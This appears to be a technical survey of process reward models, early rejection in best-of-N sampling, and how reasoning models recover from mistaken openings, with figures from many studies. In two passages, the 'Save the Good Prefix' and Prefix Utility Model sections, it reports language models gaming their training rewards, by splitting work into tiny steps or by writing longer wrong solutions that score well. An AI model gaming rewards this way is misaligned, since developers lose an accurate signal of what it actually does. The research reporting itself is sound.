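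The weights on the two penalties also affect accuracy. The lookahead consistency penalty pushes a reward model's early and late scores to agree. In tests on the Llama model, using this penalty alone at its normal weight of 0.01 raised midpoint accuracy from 53.4% to 77.9% and left whole-answer accuracy unchanged. At a weight of 1, whole-answer accuracy fell from 92.6% to 72.8%.

The 88.9% also depends on the Skywork dataset, where the better answer is fairly easy to spot. When Nikulkov trained and tested on HH-RLHF, the new method got 66.1% at the midpoint and 72.5% on whole answers. A model trained on Skywork and tested on HH-RLHF got 58.0% and 62.6%. It lost much of its accuracy at both points, so the change of dataset hurt the midpoint scores no more than the final ones.

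Nikulkov tested the new method on mathematics with ProcessBench, a set of worked solutions in which a judge has to find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. Its F1 scores combine accuracy on wrong solutions with accuracy on correct ones. A Llama model trained on mathematics with the new method averaged 44.9, against 43.2 for the best version of ImplicitPRM. Both learned only from whether final answers were right. A Qwen process reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on labels for individual steps, averaged 73.5. The new method averaged only 23.7 when Nikulkov trained it on the general Skywork data, so forecasting well on chat answers did not make it good at finding mistakes in mathematics.

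However, ProcessBench is not a pure test of forecasting. A judge that estimated V exactly might barely lower its score after a wrong step if the model usually corrected the mistake, and ProcessBench would count that as a failure.

Nikulkov also used the scores in reinforcement learning, where a language model learns from the scores its answers get. The usual method trains a separate network to estimate V during the run. Using the new reward model to estimate V as well, without further training, reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with comparable results. The mid-answer scores are therefore useful even though they are not exactly V, as the previous section described.

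### Rejecting weak candidates early

In *best-of-N* sampling, a program writes N complete answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Sun and colleagues' *speculative rejection* stops most candidates partway through. Short texts take up little memory on a graphics processor (GPU), so the program can begin with far more candidates than it has memory to finish.

1. The program starts a very large batch of answers to one prompt, for example 5,000.
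2. The model extends all of them until the GPU is about to run out of memory.
3. The reward model scores every unfinished answer.
4. The program drops the lowest-scoring fraction, such as half, which frees memory for the others to grow.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until all the remaining answers are finished.
6. It returns the finished answer with the highest score.

The cutoff is relative to other answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't matter if all the partial scores are too low. In the bank-theft example, stopping every answer with a lower partial score than the eventual winner could have saved about 85.5% of the tokens without losing the winner. But the winner isn't known until the answers are finished, so the method drops a fixed fraction instead. Dropping a smaller fraction each time keeps more slow starters and leads to higher final scores, but takes somewhat longer.

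With one combination of Llama model and reward model, best-of-N needed between 16 and 32 GPUs to match the reward that speculative rejection reached on one. Sun and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare the chosen answers with the best of 120. Averaged over three language models, speculative rejection won 66.2% of these comparisons, while the best of 3,840 complete answers won 62.9%. With Mistral-7B, however, speculative rejection won 69.4% and the best of 3,840 won 76.1%.

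This works even though the program makes its biggest cut when the scores are least informative. Suppose 3,840 candidates share the memory that would hold 120 finished answers. Ignoring the memory taken up by the prompt, they fill it when each is about one thirty-second of its full length. At that point, a score that reflects only the text so far has a correlation of 0.18 with the final score. If the program drops the lower-scoring half, it loses the eventual best candidate about a quarter of the time. But with thousands of candidates, others are usually almost as good.

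Early rejection can help even when the partial score has no foresight. In the earlier example, the program scores the first 32 tokens of 16 candidates, each 200 tokens long when complete, and finishes only the best four. A score with no foresight would have a correlation of 0.4 with the final score, and the candidate that would have finished best would be among those four only about half the time. If final scores are normally distributed, the best of the four would average about 1.45 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.77 for the best of all 16. But the same 1,184 tokens would produce only about six complete answers without early rejection, and the best of six would average 1.27.

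One of Sun and colleagues' experiments comes close to this case. They replaced the reward model with the language model's own average log-probability per token, aiming to find the most probable answer by that measure. Speculative rejection was on average about 40 times as fast as best-of-3,840, partly because the comparison used inefficient software. The answers it found were also more probable on average. An average over tokens already includes every token written so far, so the program can drop weak candidates without predicting anything about the rest.

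Cheshmi and colleagues (2025) applied early rejection to mathematics. Their program scores a reasoning step before the model finishes writing it. They prove, under certain assumptions, that the risk of discarding the best partial solution falls exponentially as the scored text gets longer. The savings described earlier are easier to achieve in mathematics than in open-ended writing. For example, if six of 16 candidates would reach the right answer, the program can discard five of them and still succeed.

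Quamar and colleagues rely on early scores even more heavily. Their program writes several candidates for each block of text, keeps only the highest-scoring one and continues from there, so a candidate that starts badly has no chance to recover. They compared three ways of dividing the same total number of candidates: more for the early blocks (for example 64, 32, 16 and 8), 30 for each block, and more for the later blocks. On school mathematics with Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 preferred the results to the model's unguided answers 77%, 75% and 65% of the time, respectively. With 300 prompts, the two-point gap between the first two could easily be chance. Using more candidates for later blocks was clearly worse here and for most of the other models they tested. Choosing among many openings evidently helps, even when the score used to choose is only moderately accurate.

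Whether a search is worthwhile can still depend on the type of reward model. Qiu and colleagues built a tree search that drops weak openings and grows new branches from strong ones. When an ordinary reward model scored the openings, the search's answers beat best-of-N's only 51% to 53% of the time with the same amount of compute. When they instead scored openings with token probabilities, much as ImplicitPRM does but with more weight on early tokens, the win rate rose to 58% to 64% with the better of the two scoring models they tried.

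Even with better training, a good answer can score badly at first. Nikulkov asked for the capital of Italy and tracked the retrained 32B model's score for the answer "It is Rome". The score fell during "It is", then rose sharply at "Rome". A program that compared openings after two words might have dropped this answer in favour of one that began with a wrong city.

This hardly matters on an easy question, because another candidate will probably say "Rome" straight away. Losing the ticket answer described earlier, which gives £37 before correcting itself to £47, matters just as little if other candidates get the sum right first time. The danger is greater on problems that a model seldom solves without first going wrong. Most of the candidates that would end well may look bad when the program makes its first cut, and even a batch of thousands may contain few good replacements.

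## Scoring reasoning steps when errors may be corrected later

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, including an error that the language model corrects two steps later. How it should score that error depends on what the process reward model is for. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, note that researchers use the name for two kinds of model. One judges whether each step is correct, and the other estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, propose a third approach, measuring how much a partial solution raises that chance.

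### One solution and three scores

Suppose a school buys 6 boxes of 24 pencils and gives away 30, and a model has to work out how many are left. Starting from scratch, it gets this right 80% of the time. The table shows one of its solutions, with invented success rates.

| Step | Is the step correct? | Chance of success from here (V) | Gain over starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Pencils left = 6 × 24 − 30." | Yes | 85% | +5 points |
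| 2. "6 × 24 = 124." | No | 45% | −35 points |
| 3. "124 − 30 = 94." | Disputed | 30% | −50 points |
| 4. "Check: 6 × 20 = 120 and 6 × 4 = 24, so 6 × 24 is 144, not 124." | Yes | 95% | +15 points |
| 5. "144 − 30 = 114." | Yes | 100% | +20 points |

V falls only to 45% at the error because this model often checks its work.

For one model and one problem, the gain is V minus a constant, here 80%, so both measures rank prefixes in the same order. Across problems, the rankings can differ. A prefix with a V of 90% has lowered the chance of success if the model solves the problem 95% of the time without it, while a prefix with a V of 40% has raised it a lot if the model normally succeeds 10% of the time.

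### Labels from people and from rollouts

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset with 800,000 labelled steps from about 75,000 solutions. Developers who train on such labels usually keep every step of a correct solution, but only the steps up to the first error in a wrong one. Gadetsky and colleagues also define their labels by the first error, because what counts as correct may become ambiguous after it. In step 3 above, for example, the subtraction is right, but 94 is not the number of pencils left, so two careful people could mark the step differently.

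A model trained this way learns to give a high probability to the marked position of the first error:

P(first error at step j) = P(step 1 correct) × … × P(step j − 1 correct) × P(step j incorrect)

For the pencil solution, this is the probability that step 1 is correct times the probability that step 2 is incorrect. Steps 3 to 5 don't appear in it, so the model learns nothing from the correction.

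Human labels are expensive, so many developers use rollouts. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, had a model complete each prefix eight times. A *soft label* is the share of completions that reach the right answer. A *hard label* is 1 if any of the eight does, and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues dropped all steps after the first step labeled 0.

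Hard labels work badly for models that correct themselves. With a V of 45%, the chance that all eight completions fail is 0.55⁸, or 0.8%, so step 2 would almost always be labeled "correct". The opposite mistake happens on difficult problems. If the model reaches the right answer from a good step only 5% of the time, that step will be labeled "incorrect" about two-thirds of the time.

The labels also depend on which model writes the completions. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, labelled 1,000 solutions twice, once with completions from a Qwen model and once with those from a Llama model. The hard labels matched on only 79% of steps, and on a smaller share in longer solutions. Labelling about a million steps with rollouts took them roughly 23,000 GPU hours.

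### Labelling the steps after an error

Yang and colleagues tested three public process reward models on solutions that all ended in the right answer. In one set, every step was correct. In the other, each solution contained an error that was later corrected. The best model classified 98% of the error-free solutions as correct, but 88% of the self-corrected ones. For the other two models, the figures fell from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%.

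A model meant to find wrong steps should give them low scores. The problem arises when a program combines the step scores into one score for the solution. Zhang and colleagues multiply them. Suppose a model scores correct steps at 0.95 and wrong ones at 0.1, and counts step 3 as wrong. The full pencil solution then gets 0.0086, while a solution that stops after step 3 with the wrong answer gets 0.0095. The correction lowers the product because each added step multiplies it by a number below 1. Yang and colleagues instead use the last step's score, which is 0.95 for the full solution and 0.1 for the one that stops early.

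They also wrote two rules for labelling the steps that follow an error:

- *Error propagation*: a step that builds on an earlier error, without correcting it or trying something new, is incorrect.
- *Error cessation*: a step that corrects the error, or starts a new approach that is free of errors, is correct.

Under these rules, step 3 is incorrect, and steps 4 and 5 are correct. Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model apply the rules, and human reviewers accepted 96.3% of its labels, compared with 66.8% of GPT-4o's. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter process reward model on 1.7 million of the o1 labels. When the trained model chose among 64 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it picked a correct one 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the best rival.

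The labels after the first error were only part of the reason. When Yang and colleagues discarded those labels and added enough solutions to keep the total number of labels the same, accuracy on MATH500 stayed at 79.2%. On the 30 harder problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, the version with the later labels solved seven and the other solved five, a difference too small to be conclusive. The later labels clearly provide more training data from each solution, but it is less certain that they also teach a model something special about corrections.

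### Learning the chance of success, and how far to trust it

If V is the target, a developer doesn't need step labels. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model by giving every prefix of a solution the same label as the solution's final answer. All five prefixes of the pencil solution get the label "success", even the one that ends in "124". They point out that this label doesn't mean each step is correct. Other solutions with the same error will fail, and over many examples the labels average out to the chance of success. Nikulkov's retrained reward models rely on the same averaging.

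Gao and colleagues' Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model changes the training of ImplicitPRM, the token-scoring technique from the previous section. ImplicitPRM's training constrains only the total score for a whole solution, so the total can be right while the scores of individual steps are wrong. The new method averages the token scores up to each point and trains that average directly, pushing it above a margin m in successful solutions and below −m in failed ones. With a small Qwen3 model, this raised the F1 score on ProcessBench, the error-finding test described earlier, from 25.4 to 39.1. With an eight-billion-parameter model, F1 rose only from 42.2 to 45.6, and the accuracy of choosing among finished solutions hardly changed.

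Gao and colleagues also varied the weight of prefixes in training. The small Qwen3 model became better at finding errors when early prefixes had more weight, and better at choosing among finished solutions when late ones did. One would expect this if the early scores have to show where a solution goes wrong, while the choice between finished solutions depends mostly on how they end.

A single predicted V leaves out how well founded the prediction is. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* trains a model, BetaPRM, to output two numbers for each prefix: the predicted chance of success, μ, and a concentration, κ, which is higher when the prediction is more reliable. Together they describe a Beta distribution, a bell-like or flatter curve over the possible values of V, with standard deviation

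σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

If the predicted success rate μ is 45%, a κ of 4 gives a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and a κ of 60 gives 6. The training data record how many of 16 rollouts succeeded from each prefix. The model is trained to assign high probability to those counts, with an extra penalty when κ is high but μ is far from the observed share of successes. A low κ means that the estimate of the success rate is uncertain, not that success and failure are equally likely. A prefix that succeeds exactly half the time can have a high κ if the model has good evidence for that rate.

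This helps a program decide where to use computation. The program writes a few solutions and stops if the best one's cautious score is higher than every other solution's optimistic score. Otherwise, it takes the strongest of the other solutions, cuts it just before the first step with a low cautious score, and writes new continuations from there. If no step scores that low, it cuts before the most uncertain one. On four mathematics benchmarks, with models that can read diagrams, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always writing 16 solutions, and accuracy rose slightly. A version that used only predicted success often needed even fewer tokens but was less accurate. BetaPRM was no better than a standard process reward model at finding wrong steps, so κ helps the program choose between solutions but doesn't help it check them.

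### The Prefix Utility Model

Zhou and colleagues measure gain with a group of six small "student" models. Student s solves problem x eight times from scratch and eight times starting from prefix p. Writing q for its success rate, the gain is:

gain(s, x, p) = q(s, x, p) − q(s, x, no prefix)

They rescale each student's gains so that no student dominates the average, which is meant to capture how useful a prefix is to solvers in general. The students agreed closely on how gains change over the course of a solution, but only moderately on individual prefixes. Students of similar ability agreed more.

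The Prefix Utility Model then learns from pairs of prefixes for the same problem. Some pairs come from one solution cut at two points. Others come from two solutions cut at nearly the same length, so that the model can't simply prefer longer text. If U is the model's score and Δ = U(first prefix) − U(second prefix), training minimises:

−[t × log σ(Δ) + (1 − t) × log(1 − σ(Δ))]

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The target t is 1 if the first prefix has the higher average gain, 0 if the second does, and 0.5 if the difference is too small to trust.

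Both prefixes in a pair belong to the same problem, so each student's success rate from scratch cancels out of the comparison. The labels are therefore almost the same as if Zhou and colleagues had compared V directly. In practice, their method differs in averaging over several students, and perhaps in its choice of pairs.

In a beam search that began with 100 candidates for each MATH500 problem, a Llama model reached 73.6% accuracy with the Prefix Utility Model, 65.6% with the best rival, and 23.0% with a standard process reward model. The standard model had reached 43.2% with only four candidates, so the larger search made it worse. A wider search gives a flawed scorer more chances to overrate a bad prefix. But the standard model was trained on hard rollout labels, so this result gives little evidence of how a scorer trained on human labels would have done.

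Zhou and colleagues also used the Prefix Utility Model's scores in reinforcement learning, rewarding each new stretch of text for raising the score of the prefix. Adding this reward to the usual one for right answers raised average accuracy from 55.2% to 58.1%. When they removed the reward for right answers, accuracy was still 57.2% with the Prefix Utility Model, but it ended below 49% with two rival scorers because the language model learned to write longer solutions that scored well and were wrong more often.

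No single way of averaging over students will suit every solver. Giving more weight to weak students worked better for a weaker model, and giving more weight to strong students worked better for a stronger one. All of these tests were in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

### Rewarding the good part of a failed solution

Ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers treats every step of a failed solution as equally bad. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 failed solutions and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps.

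They then tested whether these openings were useful. On eight of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a model failed all 32 attempts but reached the right answer at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 32 continuations from each of up to 32 openings gave the model up to 1,024 further tries. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts would fail the first 32 tries 94% of the time, and would succeed at least once in 1,024 more tries from scratch 87% of the time.

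The training method uses a process reward model to score each step, and treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the first error. Every token of a correct solution gets a credit of 1. In a failed solution, the tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The program then subtracts the average credit of all the attempts at that problem, so that training encourages the better attempts.

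At first the language model exploited this by splitting its work into many tiny steps, which moved more text ahead of the first error. Liu and colleagues stopped most of the splitting by withholding the credit from the last part of the correct opening. With that change, three Qwen models averaged 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points higher accuracy across eight benchmarks than with ordinary training. Mixing the raw step scores into the reward instead made all three models perform worse than ordinary training did.

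A solution that corrects its error and ends well gets full credit under this scheme, so the disputed labels don't affect its score. The scheme is less fair to a solution that makes an error, corrects it, and then fails for some other reason, because it gives credit only for the steps before the first error and none for the correction.

### Promise and progress in tasks made of many actions

Step correctness is harder to define for an *agent*, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as clicks on a shopping site. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that opens the wrong page and immediately presses the back button. The click was a poor choice, but it may delay the agent only slightly.

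They therefore train a model on two quantities. *Promise* is V, the chance of success after an action. *Progress* is the change in promise from one action to the next. In the pencil solution, step 4 has a promise of 95% and a progress of +65 points. Steps 2 to 4 contribute −40, −15 and +65 points, which add up to +10, the same as going straight from 85% to 95%. A model rewarded for progress therefore gains nothing by making a mistake just to correct it.

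Xi and colleagues argue that promise alone is not enough, so they also train the model on progress, the change in promise from one step to the next. This helps because learned promise scores are inexact, and training on the changes makes the model's scores depend more on what each action did. If promise scores were exact, progress could be calculated from them. In Xi and colleagues' example, an agent has to leave a page to log in before it can post a comment there. An exact promise score would not fall when the agent opens the login page, since logging in is necessary.

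On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, a search with a small Qwen model succeeded 76.0% of the time when its scorer was trained on both promise and progress, and 54.5% when the scorer was trained on promise alone. The gap was 12 points in a crafting game but less than one point in a simple grid world. The progress target doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two scorers got their training values in different ways, but removing that target lowered the results. WebShop allows only six rounds of interaction, so a wrong click and a return use a third of them. V accounts for those lost rounds, unlike a label of "correct" or "incorrect".

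### When to use which measure

The best argument for scoring steps by their correctness is that bad reasoning can produce a right answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is right. After that step, the chance of reaching the right answer is close to 100%, so a scorer trained only on final answers would rate it highly. Zhang and colleagues found that language models regularly reach right answers through flawed steps, and that many process reward models accept such solutions.

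Whether a step is correct also doesn't depend on which model continues from it, so the same labels can stay useful for years. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, have to keep retraining their scorer as the language model changes. Correctness is the right target for checking a proof, marking homework or finding the first error in a finished solution, and training on human labels seems to work best for it. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, a model trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples scored 56.5 on ProcessBench, while one trained on 860,000 rollout-labelled examples scored 40.1.

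The order reversed when the same two models chose the best of eight solutions. The rollout-label model scored 65.9% and the human-label model scored 64.9%. That difference is small, and taking the most common answer did better than either, at 66.2%.

V is the better target when searching through unfinished solutions, because the model may still correct an error. The scorer should learn from continuations written by the model that will finish the solution, or by similar models. Gain is the natural measure when the alternative is to start again. After step 3 of the pencil solution, gain is −50 points, so a fresh attempt is better unless it takes much more compute than continuing.

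## How often reasoning models recover from a wrong start

A reasoning model that starts badly often still reaches the right answer on an easy question, but much less often on a hard one. Published results vary widely, partly because researchers mean different things by a bad start. A bad start can be an opening from which the model can't yet give the right answer, an opening taken from a failed attempt, or an error that the researchers inserted. An opening the model wrote is its *own prefix*, and one that somebody else inserted into its answer is an *imposed prefix*.

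### Drawing an answer from the first step

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, had two models write 64 solutions to each of 60 questions from AIME 2024 and 2025. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, because reasoning models often write that word when they change approach. They cut the reasoning there, added the marker that ends it, and had the model answer immediately. They counted the first step as right if that answer was right.

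They then compared this early answer with the model's answer after its full reasoning, leaving out questions the model always or never solved. With a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a wrong first step lowered the chance of a right final answer by 40 percentage points on average. The drop was 43 points on questions the model solved at most a third of the time and 33 points on those it solved more than two-thirds of the time.

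These gaps limit the possible recovery rates. On the easiest questions, the model must have succeeded after somewhere between 34% and 67% of its wrong first steps, and on the hardest, after at most 33%.

Across all questions, the correlation between a right first step and a right final answer was 0.60. Some of this probably comes from difficulty, since hard questions make both more likely to be wrong. For two yes-or-no outcomes with a similar spread, the correlation roughly equals the gap in final success rates between right and wrong starts, so 0.60 is higher than a 40-point gap among questions of similar difficulty would suggest.

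A "wrong" first step may also contain no error, because the model may not have got far enough to answer. Liao and colleagues print two examples of flawed first steps with notes on the mistakes. One example is about colouring the sides of a two-by-two grid of squares. Its first "mistake" is the assumption that each square has two shared and two unshared sides, which is true. Its second "mistake" is treating the sides as nodes in a graph, which is roundabout but not wrong.

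Their method for building a test set gives another estimate of recovery. The DeepSeek model wrote up to eight first steps for each of about 100 competition questions, and 495 of these steps led to a wrong answer when the reasoning was cut off there. That model and a larger one then each continued from all 495 steps. At least one model reached the right answer from 194 of them (39%), so the better model recovered from between 20% and 39%. Some questions were probably too hard for either model even from scratch.

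### A wrong start compared with a fresh one

The 40-point gap is between a wrong start and a right one. Anyone deciding whether to abandon an attempt needs to compare a wrong start with a fresh one, and that gap is smaller. Liao and colleagues measured it with their test set, LaBoR, which pairs each of 53 questions with a first step from which neither DeepSeek model had recovered. Eight models answered each question with and without the bad first step. Seven lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points of accuracy, or only two to six questions. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, solved 47.2% either way.

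Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun, Half Done*, found larger effects, which they named the *beginning lock-in effect*. For each question in AIME 2024 and in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they collected four correct and four incorrect solutions from DeepSeek models. They then had the model continue eight times from the first 15% of each solution's tokens. Openings from incorrect solutions lowered accuracy by up to 27.5 points, and openings from correct ones raised it by up to 20.2. Both kinds of opening came from the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the difference.

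The gap between the two kinds also shows how much of the outcome the opening has settled. If V is the chance of a right answer, then for attempts at a single question:

average V of openings that ended right − average V of openings that ended wrong = variance of V / variance of the outcome

The gap would be 100 points if the opening fully determined the outcome and zero if it had no effect. Here it was at most 27.5 + 20.2 = 47.7 points, so the first 15% of the text left more than half of the variation between attempts at the same question undetermined, which makes "lock-in" a strong word for the effect. The correlation limit described earlier is the square root of the variance ratio, which is at most 0.477 here, so even a perfect judge of these openings would reach a correlation of no more than about 0.69 when comparing attempts at the same question.

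Sun and colleagues report that the effect grows as the opening gets longer and levels off at about 35% of the text. They applied this in training by updating the model only on the first 15% of each solution, later extended to 35%. They rewarded each opening by the number of its continuations that reached the right answer, in effect a rollout estimate of V. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was up to 18 points higher than with competing training methods.

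### Rechecking an answer seldom changes it

Reasoning models often state an answer partway through their reasoning and then check it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models. They used another language model to find each candidate answer in the reasoning, and treated the text between one candidate and the next as a recheck. More than 90% of rechecks left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

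That 2% is a share of all rechecks, including those of answers that were already right, so the chance of correcting a wrong answer is higher. Kang and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points between the first candidate and the final answer. If a model's first candidates are right 70% of the time and its final answers 73%, it has corrected at least three of every 30 wrong candidates, or 10%. That is a modest gain, given that the text after the first candidate took up 17% to 48% of the tokens. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

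The low correction rate covers only errors still present when the model reaches its first candidate answer, so it leaves out any the model corrects earlier. In the pencil solution from the previous section, the model gives 94 as its answer before it corrects its multiplication. If it had corrected the multiplication straight away, its first candidate would have been right and the recovery would not have been counted.

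Liao and colleagues tested how models recheck solutions. They took the summary a model wrote after correctly solving a problem, changed the final number by 1 or 10, and placed the summary at the start of the model's reasoning, followed by "Alternatively". One altered summary gives 103 as the sum of 100 and 13.

| Model | Right after an unaltered solution | Right after an altered solution | Tokens written after an altered solution |
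|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | 1,120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 8,087 |

Qwen3-8B wrote far more than the other model and recovered more often, but it also abandoned more right answers. The comparison covers only two models, so the extra text may not explain either difference.

Kang and colleagues also tested whether training on more rechecks teaches a model to correct itself. They cut the same solutions after each candidate answer, from the first to the sixth, and trained two small models on each version. Training on solutions with six candidates instead of one raised accuracy by about four points. Only 0.3 points of that gain came from corrections, and the rest came from better first candidates. However, they kept only solutions that were right at every cut, so the first candidates must have been right and the extra rechecks contained almost no corrections for a model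 to learn from.

### Turning points late in an answer

An answer that starts well can also go wrong late. Bigelow and colleagues' method shows where this happens by swapping in alternatives at each token and counting the final answers. They applied it to 30 GPT-3.5 answers for each of seven tasks and used a statistical test to find abrupt shifts in the distribution of final answers.

The share of answers with at least one such shift depended heavily on the task. It was 63% when the model had to join the last letters of four names, 43% on exam questions from many subjects, between 27% and 32% on mathematics problems and multi-step trivia, 7% for short stories, and zero for a simple puzzle about coin flips. In three of the tasks, many shifts came close to the end.

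In one physics question, the model wrote an equation that gives the right answer, 8.9 m/s², but then stated the result as 9.8. For the first digit of the result, it gave the token "9" a 54% probability and "8" 29%. A judge who had read everything before that token would have had good reason to expect the right answer.

GPT-3.5 wrote short solutions and rarely rechecked them, so a reasoning model might have caught the mistake. The method also uses about a million tokens for each answer, which is far too many for a program that has to decide whether to stop the model while it is writing.

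### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, the numbers the model computes at each token. It adds little computation because the model produces those numbers anyway. Researchers have trained some probes to predict whether an answer reached partway through the reasoning is correct, and others to detect when the model has finished the useful part of its work.

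Like the other early judges described above, a probe for correctness can score well just by detecting which questions are hard. Suppose a model solves half of the questions 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, and a probe detects only which half a question belongs to. If we count ties as half right, the probe will rank a right attempt above a wrong one 85% of the time when the two are drawn from the whole test, but only 50% of the time when both are attempts at the same question.

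Sun and colleagues controlled for question difficulty by comparing openings from attempts at the same question. Liao and colleagues grouped questions by difficulty, which controls for it only partly because difficulty still varies within each group.

In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) train a probe to recognise when a model first reaches its final answer, whether or not that answer is right. The probe is a copy of the model's last layer with a new output attached. Another reasoning model makes the training labels by reading each completed solution and finding where the final answer first appears. Tokens before that point get the label 0, and the rest get 1. While the probed model is writing, the program ends its reasoning once most of the probe's last ten predictions are 1.

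Such a probe has signals to detect. Averaged over 3,200 solutions, the model's confidence in its next token changes sharply where the answer appears. The words "hmm" and "okay" are more common before that point, and "another" is more common after it.

Answers that the model later corrects are harder for the probe. In the pencil solution, the final answer is 114, so the tokens at "94" get the label 0 even though they look like a final answer. To avoid stopping there, the probe has to predict that the model will correct this answer. Nagle and colleagues shortened the reasoning by 14% to 55% on average, and in 14 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark no rival method was better on both accuracy and length. But if corrections are as rare as Kang and colleagues found, a probe that missed all of them could still have good average accuracy.

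### What early stopping loses

Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, found that five reasoning models wrote between 41% and 52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer. Stopping at that point would save this text, but it is hard to tell when a model has reached its final answer. Several methods interrupt the reasoning to ask for a trial answer and use that answer to decide whether to stop. The table shows their average results on five mathematics and science benchmarks.

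| Rule for stopping | DeepSeek 7B: accuracy | DeepSeek 7B: tokens saved | Qwen3-30B: accuracy | Qwen3-30B: tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 58.0% | 0% | 81.7% | 0% |
| Consecutive trial answers agree | 35.1% | 81.9% | 23.2% | 90.9% |
| Trial answer passes a confidence threshold | 57.9% | 21.5% | 81.3% | 22.4% |
| PUMA, the method of Min and colleagues | 60.2% | 35.6% | 82.5% | 28.2% |

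Stopping when trial answers agree hurt the stronger model most. Qwen3-30B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 83.3% to zero. The rule cut off about nine-tenths of the model's text, so it evidently stopped the model long before it had worked out the answer. Two trial answers in a row can agree simply because the model has made no progress between them.

PUMA requests trial answers only after a new step repeats the content of the one before it, and it stops the reasoning if those answers are confident and stay the same. When Min and colleagues requested trial answers after every step instead, the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell by 4.1 points. Removing the confidence requirement lowered it by 6.5 points. A fallback rule also ends long stretches of repetition late in the reasoning, even if the trial answers have not passed all the checks.

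A model that answers wrongly after an early stop might have been wrong anyway. A *premature exit* is a stop that loses an answer the model would otherwise have got right. Min and colleagues separated these cases by comparing each early-stopped answer with the model's answer after full reasoning. When PUMA stopped after its normal checks, 69% to 72% of answers were right both ways, and few were right only with full reasoning. When the fallback rule stopped the reasoning, 53% to 68% were wrong both ways, so its low accuracy came mostly from questions the model also failed with full reasoning.

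The models got some problems wrong with full reasoning but right when stopped early. Min and colleagues attribute these cases to models reaching the right answer and then drifting away from it. That surely happens, but a full solution is only one rollout, so chance may explain some of the cases where further reasoning seemed to fix or spoil an answer.

Kang and colleagues tried their own method, which stops the reasoning once it contains a few plausible candidate answers. It used 24.5% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, about as much as rechecking had added.

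### Which wrong starts a model recovers from

The kind of mistake matters a good deal. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted four kinds of unhelpful text at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue:

- rambling with no information about the problem
- reasoning about an unrelated question, such as photosynthesis when the user had asked about a polynomial
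- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- a full attempt at the right question that reached a wrong answer

All four kinds of wrong start lowered accuracy. Rambling did relatively little harm, while unrelated reasoning, full wrong attempts and full solutions to an altered question did the most. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

The models could usually recognise the same text as unhelpful when asked about it directly. The larger ones were almost perfect at spotting reasoning about an unrelated question, yet they often continued it when it appeared in their own reasoning. Yang and colleagues read 30 failures of a 70-billion-parameter model that had started with a short piece of unrelated reasoning. In 28 of them, the model continued that reasoning. In 29, it stopped to reconsider at least once, but it checked details of the wrong problem and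 did not return to the user's question. A word such as "wait" in the reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model will recover.

Larger models were not always better at recovering. After a short piece of unrelated reasoning was inserted, the smallest DeepSeek model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, although the largest was better at the same questions without the insertion. On LaBoR, where the bad first steps addressed the right question, the largest model was the only one that lost no accuracy. These results don't necessarily conflict. Size may help a model recover from ordinary mistakes but not from unrelated text, which it would rarely write itself.

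Training also makes a large difference. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, and measured how often the model still reached the right result. The *blind spot* is the share of the model's success that disappears when the error is in its own answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

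Across 14 models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. In one example, the model ends its answer after the inserted statement that 1 + 1 is 3, but corrects the same statement when it appears in the user's message. Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one. Tsui traces the difference to the training data. Most examples used to train ordinary chat models contain no words that could mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while typical examples from reasoning models contain dozens. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76%.

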